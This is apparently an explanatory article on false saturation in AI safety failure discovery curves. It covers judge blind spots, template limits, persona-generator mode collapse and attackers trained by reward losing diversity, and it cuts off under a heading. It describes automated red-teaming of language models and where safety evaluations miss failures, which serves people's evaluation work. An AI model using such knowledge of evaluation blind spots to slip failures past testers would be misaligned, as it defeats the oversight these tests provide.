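# False saturation in AI safety failure discovery curves

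## What a failure discovery curve records and why it flattens

A failure discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures testers have found in a system against the number of tests they have run. AI safety teams use these curves to help judge when they have tested enough, since they cannot run every possible test. The curve usually climbs steeply at first, as testers find the common failures, and then starts to level off. It is flat or nearly flat once hundreds of further tests reveal nothing new, and testers then tend to conclude that few failures remain.

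That conclusion may be right. In true saturation, the curve flattens because testers have found nearly all the failures in the space of interest. In false saturation, the curve can look exactly the same, but it flattens because the testing method can no longer find or count the many failures that remain.

A failure is distinct if the counting rule treats it as different from all earlier ones. A plot without such a rule may never flatten. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents an automated system for attacking software agents and includes plots of both kinds. One shows the total number of successful attacks against the number of attack samples generated. It rises steadily, and would keep rising even if every success exploited the same weakness. After 1,500 samples, about 20% of the attacks through the agent's environment and 46% of those through its internal state were succeeding. The other plot is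 much closer to a discovery curve. It counts the combinations of risk category and attack strategy that the samples have covered. Repeats add nothing to this count, so the line must level off by the time every combination has been covered.

### The testing pipeline

Suppose a team is testing an assistant that remembers past conversations and keeps a profile of each user. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a biscuit recipe in June, the assistant should account for the allergy. The team simulates users, and every test passes through the same chain of parts, called the testing pipeline.

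A persona generator, usually a program built on a language model, writes a description of a user, including age, job, health and what the person has told the assistant before. A prompt template turns the description into a test by filling in the assistant's memory and profile, adding any earlier conversation and supplying the message to be answered. The tested model replies, and a judge, which may be another model, a classifier or a fixed rule, labels the reply as a failure or not. A deduplication rule then compares each failure with those already on the list, and the curve rises by one only if the rule counts it as new.

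*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with much the same layout, though without memory or profiles. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures.) A language model expands and mutates curated prompts in six threat categories into attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. A detector then scores each reply by keywords, similarity to known failure patterns and behavioural signs such as unusual wordiness. The search ends when the prompt budget runs out or when coverage shows diminishing returns, so a plateau is one of the stopping rules.

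With equal query budgets, this system found 47 validated vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker, 18 for stock attack templates, 12 for three human experts, and 5 for random prompts. Wei and colleagues also report that their system kept finding new vulnerabilities after the other methods had plateaued. If so, those plateaus were false saturation, because every method attacked the same model. Wei and colleagues built the winning system, which is a reason to discount the size of the gap, but the inference holds as long as a fair number of the extra vulnerabilities are real.

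Their ablations (runs with one part switched off) also lowered the count, although the target was no safer. Without the detector's similarity check, the count fell from 47 to 42 and one of the six categories disappeared from the results. Without the instructions that guide the attack-writing model, it fell to 31.

Ordinary software testing has a similar case. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compares two ways of generating test inputs for 24 programming problems, with the same number of inputs for each method. Random generation gained most of its coverage early and then flattened, while the inputs written by an AI agent kept adding coverage to the end. Someone who saw only the random curve would have had little reason to suspect that more coverage was possible.

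### Why the curve bends

Suppose that the tests are independent and that each one has the same probability $p_i$ of revealing failure $i$. A single test misses the failure with probability $1-p_i$, and $n$ tests in a row all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The chance of having found it at least once is whatever is left over. Adding this up over all failures gives the expected height of the curve after $n$ tests:

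$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

If $p_i = 0.01$, the chance of finding the failure is about 63% after 100 tests and more than 99% after 500. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression to criticise inflated attack statistics, showing that a harmful prompt that gets through only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries.

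The expected gain from one more test is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, and every term in that sum shrinks (or stays at zero) as $n$ grows, so the expected curve for a fixed pipeline can only slow down. Tests tend to find the easy failures first, then mostly find them again, with longer and longer gaps between new ones. This happens whether the pipeline can reach every failure in the system or only a tenth of them. Flattening alone is therefore weak evidence that the curve is approaching the total number of failures in the system rather than the fraction the pipeline can reach.

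In the formula, the curve flattens towards the number of failures with $p_i$ above zero. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats software testing as a kind of species discovery and describes a similar ceiling for fuzzers, which are programs that feed many generated inputs to other programs. He defines the ceiling as what the same fuzzer could discover in the same program given unlimited time. A different fuzzer may therefore have a different ceiling for the same program.

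Treating the chances $p_i$ as fixed is an idealisation. Many testing tools learn from earlier tests, which changes $p_i$ and can make the curve steepen again after it has flattened. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer that reuses inputs that reached new code had covered 70.5% of the statements in an image library after ten minutes. A statistical extrapolation predicted 71.7% coverage five minutes later, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. *CART* (2026) describes a red-teaming system in which each test likewise helps to choose the next, and reports that it discovered more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts. The formula fits best when the generator, template and judge stay the same for the whole campaign.

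### What goes into the chance of a find

For a single failure, $p_i$ is the product of three chances:

$$p_i = g_i \cdot m_i \cdot j_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the chance that the persona generator and the template produce an input that could trigger the failure, $m_i$ is the chance that the assistant then fails, and $j_i$ is the chance that the judge flags the reply. Only $m_i$ concerns the assistant. If one test in twenty involves a stored allergy and a request for food, the assistant fails to account for the allergy in 40% of those tests, and the judge flags half of those failures, then $p_i = 0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.01$.

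Kaur (2026) argues more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish the judge that testers use from the true criterion of harm, which testers usually cannot access directly.

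After these three chances, deduplication maps failures to classes, and the curve counts classes. If the rule puts two failures into one class, the curve counts them as one, even if the pipeline finds both many times. Strictly, the sum in the formula runs over classes, and the chance for a class is the chance that a test reveals at least one of its members.

The three-way split is meant for explanation. Testers shouldn't expect to estimate the factors separately from a real campaign's results, because the number of flagged cases depends only on their product. The boundaries between the factors are also somewhat arbitrary. If "an input that could trigger the failure" means any request for food, $g_i$ goes up and $m_i$ goes down, even though nothing real has changed. The split also leaves out false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two systems that both truly fail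 half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured failure rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's errors are divided differently between false alarms and missed failures. On a discovery curve, false alarms can add classes that correspond to no real failure, so the curve may climb while testers are finding no new failures.

### Low chances and zero chances

When one of the factors is small, testing finds the failure late. If the judge in the allergy example catches one lapse in fifty instead of one in two, $p_i$ falls to 0.0004 and the average wait rises from 100 tests to 2,500. A campaign of 500 tests then has only an 18% chance of finding the failure, though a long enough campaign would eventually find it.

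If one of the factors is zero, $p_i$ is zero and running the pipeline for longer will not find the failure. The failure drops out of the sum, which lowers the curve's ceiling by one unless the pipeline finds another failure in the same class. A factor may be zero because the support of the generator and template, the set of inputs they produce with non-zero probability, contains no trigger for the failure. It may also be zero because the judge has a blind spot, a kind of failure that it always or nearly always passes. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives software examples of both. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery cannot find a bug in an Android app that appears only when the battery runs low. And a fuzzer may carry out a privilege escalation attack, in which a program gains rights it should not have, but have no check that recognises it. Böhme argues that any statistical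 guarantee covers only the flaws that the fuzzer can reach and its checks can detect.

A zero in the middle factor would normally mean that the assistant does not have the failure, but whether the factor is zero can depend on the settings. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding configurations, which govern how randomly a model picks its words, and sampled 49 replies to each prompt under each configuration. For most configurations, the share of single replies that the judge marked as successful attacks stayed at about 0.2. The share of prompts with at least one such reply among the 49 rose with the randomness. Many prompts became slightly less likely to succeed, but a larger number went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. A team that tests only at the least random settings could miss such failures however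 long it tests.

In a finite campaign, the curve cannot show whether a failure that hasn't appeared has zero chance of occurring or a very small one, because either way it has produced no data point.

### An invented example with 100 failures

This example uses made-up numbers to show how far a clean-looking curve can be from the truth. The assistant with memory and profiles has 100 failures. The generator and template can reach 60 of them, and the judge can flag 45 of those. The deduplication rule sorts the 45 into 30 classes, with 15 failures in classes of their own and the other 30 in pairs.

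The 40 unreached failures might include cases where two people share a tablet and the assistant mentions one person's medical appointment in front of the other. These cases never arise if the template gives every simulated user a private device. The 15 failures that the judge passes might include a friendly, well-written almond recipe for the user with the allergy, if the judge reads only the reply and not the stored memory. A rule that groups cases by topic might put both "reveals a stored diagnosis" and "repeats an address that the user asked it to forget" under privacy.

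Let each of the 45 failures have a chance of 0.01 per test, and take a merged pair's chance as 0.02. The expected count is then

$$S(n) = 15\left(1-0.99^n\right) + 15\left(1-0.98^n\right)$$

This comes to 22.5 classes after 100 tests, 27.7 after 200 and 29.9 after 500. The next 500 tests add about 0.1. By ordinary standards this curve has saturated, and a team that ran the second 500 tests as a check would most likely think the result confirmed this.

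At that point, the team has a list of 30 entries for a system with 100 failures. Of the 70 missing from the list, 40 were never reached, 15 were missed by the judge, and 15 were each merged into a class that already had a member. More tests of the same kind would recover none of them. The 15 merged failures are in a sense already found, since their transcripts are among the flagged cases and someone could separate them by reading. The transcripts of the 15 that the judge missed probably exist too, if the team kept its logs, and a better judge could review them. The tests produced no transcripts of the 40 unreached failures.

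A second assistant could have only 30 failures, 15 with a chance of 0.01 and 15 with a chance of 0.02, all of which the pipeline reaches, flags and counts separately. Its expected curve would be the same as the first assistant's at every point. A tester could not tell from the curves that only the second assistant's saturation is true.

A very low chance of discovery can look like zero. Suppose instead that the pipeline can find the 40 missing failures, each of which would count as its own class, but that each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being found per test.

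| Tests run | Expected classes, 40 failures out of reach | Expected classes, 40 failures at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| 500 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| 100,000 | 30.0 | 55.3 |

At 500 tests the two columns differ by 0.2 of a class, and about four campaigns out of five would have found none of the 40 classes. The difference becomes clear only at a number of tests that few teams will pay for, particularly when each test is a whole conversation with a simulated user. In practice, a team at 500 tests has much the same problem in both cases, but a bigger budget helps only with the second column.

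### What testers use a plateau for

Discovery curves are most often used to decide when to stop testing. In Böhme's study of the image library, the fuzzer had discovered 4,944 execution paths and no crashes after twelve hours, and the latest path was about 18 minutes old. Twelve hours later it had found only about 150 more. That small gain looks like a reason to stop, but the fuzzer had found the latest path only 31 seconds earlier. Teams have to use evidence like this to decide whether to continue. Continuing wastes machine time if the plateau is real, and also if it is false but the team keeps the same pipeline. In the second case, the team may also come away more confident than before.

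The other use is to support a release decision. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, and individual testers decided when to stop, largely from experience. The devices include implanted heart defibrillators, and researchers had already shown that an attacker could control the shocks these deliver.

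Some work on language models makes a similar inference. *ARES* (2026) presents a system that looks for weaknesses in a language model and then repairs them. A second round of attacks, on the repaired model, found vulnerabilities 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%, and the paper treats the drop as validating the comprehensiveness of the repair. It claims to have removed the "vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities", but that depends on what counts as discoverable. A drop that large is good evidence about the kinds of weakness that the attacks can find and the scoring can recognise, but much weaker evidence about other kinds. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) goes further and postulates that the catalogue of recurring failure modes in any one application domain grows to a fixed cap and then stops. That may well be true, but a catalogue compiled through a single pipeline would also stop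 growing at the pipeline's own ceiling, so it would seem to support the postulate whether or not the postulate is true.

The two ways of misreading a plateau have different consequences. A team that mistakes a true plateau for a false one runs unnecessary tests and may release late. If it instead mistakes a false plateau for a true one, it releases the assistant with unrecorded failures, 70 in the invented example, that nobody is fixing or watching for.

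Kaur derives a release rule from this imbalance. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to $L$. Suppose $L = 100$ and the developer initially considers a given harm rate and half that rate equally likely. A test run with no harmful outputs then justifies release only if it contains at least 915 independent prompts when the higher rate is 1%, or 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

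Even those figures assume that the tests resemble real use. As Kaur points out, finding no failures on the test distribution puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two distributions. A failure that a pipeline never triggers can happen to users every day if it arises in a common situation, such as two people sharing a tablet.

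## Persona generators that keep producing similar users

A team that needs a thousand simulated users will usually ask a language model to write them. If most of these users are similar, later tests mostly repeat earlier ones, and the discovery curve flattens no matter how many failures remain. In the formula above, $g_i$, the chance that a test contains a trigger for failure $i$, becomes tiny for any failure that only unusual users provoke. Mode collapse is the term for a generator's tendency to produce a few typical outputs instead of the full range.

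Simulated users can lose variety at two stages. The generator may write similar descriptions, and the model that plays the users may behave similarly even when the descriptions differ.

### How a request for varied users produces typical ones

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software draws one. After the first phase of training, these probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes mode collapse partly to this "typicality bias" in the data. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists a second proposed cause, sharpening, in which post-training shifts probability towards outputs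 that were already likely.

Even mild sharpening can make rare users much rarer. Suppose a generator describes a certain kind of user 2% of the time before sharpening. A crude model of sharpening squares the probabilities of describing that kind of user and any other kind (0.02 and 0.98), then rescales them to add up to 1. The rare user's share falls to about 0.04%, and the average wait for one rises from 50 descriptions to about 2,400. Cubing the probabilities instead raises the wait to about 118,000 descriptions.

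In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and 78% of the replies were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, 52% of the replies were 37. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. Separate calls share no memory, so the model cannot adjust for its earlier answers. A persona generator that makes one call per user has the same problem, and adding "make this user unusual" to the prompt may just produce the same unusual user repeatedly.

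The models that Jang and colleagues compared matched requested answer proportions imperfectly even before post-training, and post-training made the mismatch worse in all three model families. The researchers measured it as total variation distance, which is 0 when the sampled answers match the requested proportions exactly and 1 when the two don't overlap at all. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every training stage, the average distance was 0.236 before post-training and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the three successive stages.

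Results differ on which training stage causes the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers preserved diversity and later training on preferences reduced it. In OLMo-2, the distance had already grown after training on example answers. Both results may be right, since the first concerns the range of meanings in free answers and the second concerns the accuracy of random draws.

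Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws, helps less than one might expect. At temperature $T$, the odds between the two leading options are $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores before conversion to probabilities. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more on some tasks. A gap of 14 gives odds of more than a million to one at $T=1$ and about 1,100 to one at $T=2$, the highest setting the service allows. Reaching odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17.

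The same model did far better when it described a whole distribution in one call. Its stated proportions, or its list of examples, came within 0.05 of the target on every task. A generator can therefore request many users in a single reply, or request a set of user types with probabilities and have an ordinary program sample from them.

This helps only with the variation that the description captures. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that life stories written by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had different facts but very similar structure and style, including stock details such as a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". Asking the model for low-probability stories along with their probabilities produced the same stylistic markers. These repeated details may not matter to a safety test, but it could matter if every story assumed that the user lives alone and owns their own phone.

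### The second loss, when a model plays the user

Better persona descriptions may not lead to more varied behaviour, because the model that plays the user has its own typical conversational style and may not follow every part of the description.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style, background and further details. They represented each persona as a vector by averaging the model's internal activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions. In one large Qwen model, the mean distance between these vectors fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as details were added, so the personas became less distinct by this measure. Distances between activations are only a proxy for differences in behaviour, but the behavioural tests gave similar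 results. Pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data did not reliably disagree when models played them, and some of the correlations were negative.

Longer descriptions can therefore make simulated users look more individual to a reader but behave more alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that some combinations of attributes performed much better than others, which suggests testing which details change behaviour rather than keeping all descriptions short.

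Simulated conversations show the same narrowing. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four language models, some of them personalised, and also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person from a stored profile. The simulated users were far more similar to one another than the real ones were and discussed different topics, but they produced the same overall ranking of the models. So a simulator can be good enough to compare two assistants on average but poor at finding the failures that a few unusual users would encounter.

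Simulated users are also too easy to deal with. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of human turns. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the agent's mistakes. The tested agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. These results show that an agreeable simulator can hide failures that real users would encounter, although the failures measured here were incomplete tasks rather than safety failures.

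### Three measures of persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, isolated the second loss. They built personas by sampling combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, occupation, politics, medical history and hobbies, instead of having a model write them. They removed 856 of the 2,000 combinations because they were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models then played all 1,144 remaining personas. Because the persona descriptions were already varied, any narrowing in the answers must have come from how the models played them.

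In the main test, each persona rated 44 statements about its personality on a five-point scale. Xiao and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point in 44-dimensional space and compared the resulting cloud of points with the answers of 2,058 real people in the United States. They call the loss of variety across the simulated population "persona collapse" and measure it in three ways.

Coverage is the share of the human range that the simulated users reach. Around each human point $x_j$, draw a ball whose radius $r_k(x_j)$ is the distance to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the fraction of the $N_h$ balls that contain at least one simulated user:

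$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_i \lVert x_j - y_i\rVert \le r_k(x_j)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ are the simulated users, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

Uniformity tests whether the users spread out or sit in clumps. Scatter random probe points over the region that the simulated users span, and let $U$ be the sum of the distances from the probes to their nearest simulated users. Then pick the same number of simulated users and let $W$ be the sum of the distances from each of them to its nearest fellow. The measure, known as the Hopkins statistic, is

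$$H = \frac{U}{U+W}$$

$H$ is about 0.5 when users are scattered at random. It approaches 1 when they are clumped, because the probes mostly land in empty space while the users are close together. It is near 0 when the users are evenly spaced, as on a grid.

Complexity is the number of independent ways in which users differ from those around them. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies them by $2^d$. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates $d$ from the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. A population can have high coverage but low complexity if its users lie along a single winding curve that passes near most of the space.

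| Population | Coverage | Uniformity ($H$) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Coverage across the eight models ran from 0.06 to 0.80. Even Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage, had only about half the human complexity. CoSER-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for role-play, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Almost all of the users generated by MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, were outside the human range, although its scores on the last two measures look excellent. When it introduced the same persona three times, the texts differed nearly as much as texts from different personas, which means much of its variety was noise.

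The human sample has a coverage of 1.00 by definition, because it is compared with itself. A new group of Americans would score a little lower. Using 1.00 as the human score hardly affects the comparison with 0.16 or 0.47, but it makes the gap to 0.80 look slightly larger than it is.

Checking the personas one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Most of the models correctly gave personas assigned a high level of a trait higher scores than those assigned a low level, but they exaggerated the difference. In every model whose rank correlation with the assigned traits exceeded 0.9, the average gap between high and low personas was more than six standard deviations. Psychologists consider a gap of two standard deviations huge.

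The models also mentioned some attributes more often than others. Averaged over the models, the personas' self-introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. These figures come from keyword matching, which misses indirect hints. But if an attribute rarely comes up in the conversation, varying it in the persona's description adds little to the test.

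### Why more personas do not close the gap

To test whether generating more users helps, Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas, in steps of 50, and computed the three measures five times at each size. The human sample approached its final values quickly. The models' personas gained little coverage or complexity as their number grew and stayed far below the human values, while their uniformity scores moved further from 0.5.

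The coverage part of this test is a kind of discovery curve, with regions of human behaviour in place of failures. It flattens well below full coverage, and Xiao and colleagues can identify this as false saturation because they have a human sample for comparison. A team with only its own simulated users would see the same plateau and could easily conclude that it had covered the range of users.

Xiao and colleagues argue that very large persona collections, such as one with a billion entries, would not solve the problem. They tested only up to 1,100 personas, so this is an extrapolation, and a slow gain can add up over a billion. But few safety teams can pay for even a hundred thousand full conversations. At the sizes they can afford, the result suggests that changing the generator or the model that plays the users would help more than adding users.

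The study is also limited because it included no leading proprietary models, though collapse persisted within the Qwen3 family from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Answering a personality questionnaire is very different from asking an assistant for help, and collapse depended heavily on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, whose personas varied so little on the questionnaire, had the highest complexity of all eight models when its personas judged 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the lowest, and all its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas. A team therefore has to measure the variety of its simulated users on the conversations it runs.

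### Generating users to cover the range

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats collapse as a problem that a better generator can reduce. It starts from a distinction between two aims. Density matching means making the simulated population resemble the real one, so that a trait found in one person in a thousand appears in about one simulated user in a thousand. Support coverage means including every kind of user at least once, however rare.

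For finding failures, covering the full range of users makes more sense than matching how common each kind of user is. A matched population of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of containing a one-in-a-thousand user, and one of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A generator that covers the range could include such a user in every batch. However, the failure rate in such a population doesn't estimate the rate in real use unless testers reweight the results by how common each kind of user is.

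The generator takes a context, such as customers of a food delivery app, and a few axes along which users should differ, such as diet and budget. The first stage writes a short outline of each user and sets their position on the axes. It writes the outlines in sequence so that later ones can take account of earlier ones. The second stage expands all the outlines into full descriptions in parallel. In one of the three starting versions, ordinary code picks well-spread positions on the axes and the language model only puts them into words, which avoids asking the model for a random draw.

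Paglieri and colleagues then improved the generator's program with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better code. A language model proposes changes to the program, the system scores the result, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. To test each version, the researchers used it to generate 25 personas, had the model Gemma 3 27B play them, and gave each persona a questionnaire. They scored the answers on six measures of diversity. They ran the search for 500 rounds and left a set of ten questionnaires out of it.

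Coverage here is the fraction of random points in the space of possible answers that lie close to some persona. The cut-off for "close" is set so that an ideally spread population of the same size would cover 99%. The persona-collapse study uses the term differently. The held-out results for populations of 25 and 100 personas were as follows.

| Generator | Coverage, 25 personas | Coverage, 100 personas |
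|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron Personas, a fixed set based on US demographics | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Two-stage generator that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Concordia, which writes formative memories | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Scores fall in the second column partly because the cut-off for "close" shrinks as the population grows. The evolved generator stayed ahead at both population sizes, though its lead over the rewritten prompt fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

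Paglieri and colleagues also compared the personality test answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people. The evolved generator covered 62.9% of the human distribution, compared with 54.1% for the rewritten prompt and 51.5% for Nemotron, and 98% of its personas fell within the human range. It matched the density of the human distribution better than the dataset based on demographic statistics did. These results suggest that the extra variety is mostly realistic, but the evolved generator still missed more than a third of the human distribution.

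### What the remedy leaves open

The questionnaires had two or three axes each, which a language model proposed. If each axis has three levels, two axes give 9 combinations and three give 27, so 25 personas can cover nearly all of them. Ten axes give 59,049. Users of an assistant with a memory differ in far more than three relevant ways, and a generator cannot deliberately cover an axis that nobody has named. If neither the team nor the model thinks of users who share a device, for example, the personas may leave them out even when coverage of the chosen axes is high.

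The scores may also make the generator look better than it is. One example persona describes its own "AGI Threat Appraisal" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) as 0.91, and the questionnaire measures exactly that trait. A model playing this persona could give an extreme answer simply because the description contains an extreme number. Matching a stated score on a questionnaire is easier than behaving like a frightened person through a long conversation.

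Paglieri and colleagues provide some evidence against this worry. They had personas argue after a car crash and tell jokes, and the evolved generator's users produced more varied text than the baseline users. Baseline users stayed polite even towards a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved generator's users lost their temper. The simulated customers described above lacked this kind of behaviour. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that measures of diversity in free text are noisy, so the questionnaire results are firmer.

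In the main experiments, Gemma both wrote the personas and played them. It may interpret its own descriptions better than another model would, or have the same gaps in both roles. When Paglieri and colleagues replaced Gemma, coverage was 0.75 with a Gemini model and 0.81 with a newer Qwen model, so the evolved program doesn't depend on Gemma. The replacement probably took over both roles, in which case the test doesn't show how much variety remains when one model writes the personas and another plays them.

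Nobody in this work counted failures, which is the largest gap for safety testing. More varied users should find more failures, because rare situations get higher values of $g_i$, but much of the added variety might not affect whether the assistant fails. A direct test would run the old and new generators against the same assistant, with the same judge and number of conversations, and compare the distinct failures.

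### Generators that narrow while they succeed

A generator can also start out producing varied users and become narrower during the campaign, especially when testers train it with a reward for each failure it provokes. Training makes methods that have worked more likely, and the reward includes nothing for trying others, so the generator gradually comes to use a few reliable ones.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this drift in a model trained to write attacks on another model. In each round of training, the attacker made 16 attempts at each of 96 goals. An attempt earned 1 if an automated judge counted it as a success and 0 if not, and training made attempts that scored above the average for their goal more likely. The defending model also trained on the successful attacks.

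To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attempts for each of 26 other goals and used a separate model to turn each text into a vector. For goal $b$ after $u$ updates, $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between pairs of these vectors. Attack diversity retention compares the total with that of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the original spread remains, and 0.75 means that a quarter has gone.

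Three separate runs ended with values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates. Over the same period, the share of goals achieved on the first attempt against the original defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. A team watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

Retention rose before it fell in two of the three runs. In the first, it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in the second it reached 1.66 after two. In the third, it started near 1 and then fell. Anyone measuring only during the first few updates would have found that training was making two of the three attackers more varied, so testers need to repeat the measurement throughout a campaign.

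The evidence is limited because all three runs used the same 26 goals, of which 25 allowed a comparison. Tava stopped training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing retention clearly below 0.75 in every run. Retention fluctuated (in the first run it rose from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point makes the final figures look somewhat more decisive than they are. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have vectors that are closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length gave final values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The decline is probably real, but about a fifth of it may come from length.

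The experiment also had no comparison run with a different reward or a fixed defender, so it cannot show which part of the training caused the narrowing. Lower retention also does not mean that the attacker found fewer distinct failures. The untrained attacker almost never succeeded on its first attempt, so much of the variety lost in training was among failed attempts. The mix of successful attacks is more informative. By the end of the first run, one of eight broad categories accounted for 79% of successes, while in the third run the largest category accounted for only 32%. Two attackers with nearly the same retention score could therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a tester.

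### Tracking the diversity of inputs

A persona generator can start producing a narrower range of users without any visible change in the success rate, so testers need to track how varied their inputs are. They can group the simulated conversations by the user's behaviour and plot the number of groups seen so far against the number of tests, next to the failure curve. If the input curve has also flattened, the generator may have stopped producing new kinds of user. If new kinds keep appearing but few reveal new failures, the generator is less likely to be the cause of the plateau, though the judge or the deduplication rule could still be.

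*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that testers could adapt. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to answers, give background and express themselves. A second model turns each description into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into 500 groups. The method compares how real and simulated users are distributed across these groups. A simulator has low recall if it rarely shows behaviours that are common among real users, and low precision if it often shows behaviours that are rare among them. Low recall can distort a discovery curve more directly, because failures that depend on the missing behaviours will rarely appear.

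One study compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For coding, two sets of real users scored 0.028 on a measure of difference, while the closest simulator scored 0.246. The simulator's score was this high even though every simulator received its goals from real conversations, which is more help than a persona generator would have.

The result depends heavily on what text the vectors are built from. When Mehri and colleagues used the raw conversations instead of the behaviour descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users, because the texts shared topics and vocabulary. A team that measures diversity by the wording of its prompts could make the same mistake and treat its users as varied just because they ask about different things.

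Most of the 24 simulators also behaved much like one another, so adding a second model to the pipeline may contribute little, even if it comes from a different company. Pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour did resemble real users more closely than either simulator alone, and the same grouping method can identify such pairs before a campaign begins.

An average diversity score can still hide a large gap on an important feature. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), purpose-built personas overlapped with 79% of the human distribution, averaged over 19 features of behaviour, compared with 56% for the standard simulator. Their overlap was 92% on formality but only 53% on the length of the opening message. If an assistant tends to fail when people open with a few vague words, the overlap on message length is more useful to testers than the average.

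## Fixed prompt templates and scripted conversation histories

A persona generator that covered every kind of user could still produce similar tests, because each persona is inserted into a prompt template, a fixed text with a few slots. Only the contents of the slots change between tests. For the assistant with memory, the template might list the user's age, job and health condition and always end with the question "What should I cook tonight?"

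The template fixes the wording, the order in which facts appear, the number of turns, how the assistant receives its memory, and when the risky request arrives. A persona may include a husband who shares the tablet, but that detail never reaches the assistant if the template has no slot for it. A template can therefore make unusual inputs impossible, so that $g_i$ is exactly zero, whereas persona collapse makes them rare.

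### What three slots can cover

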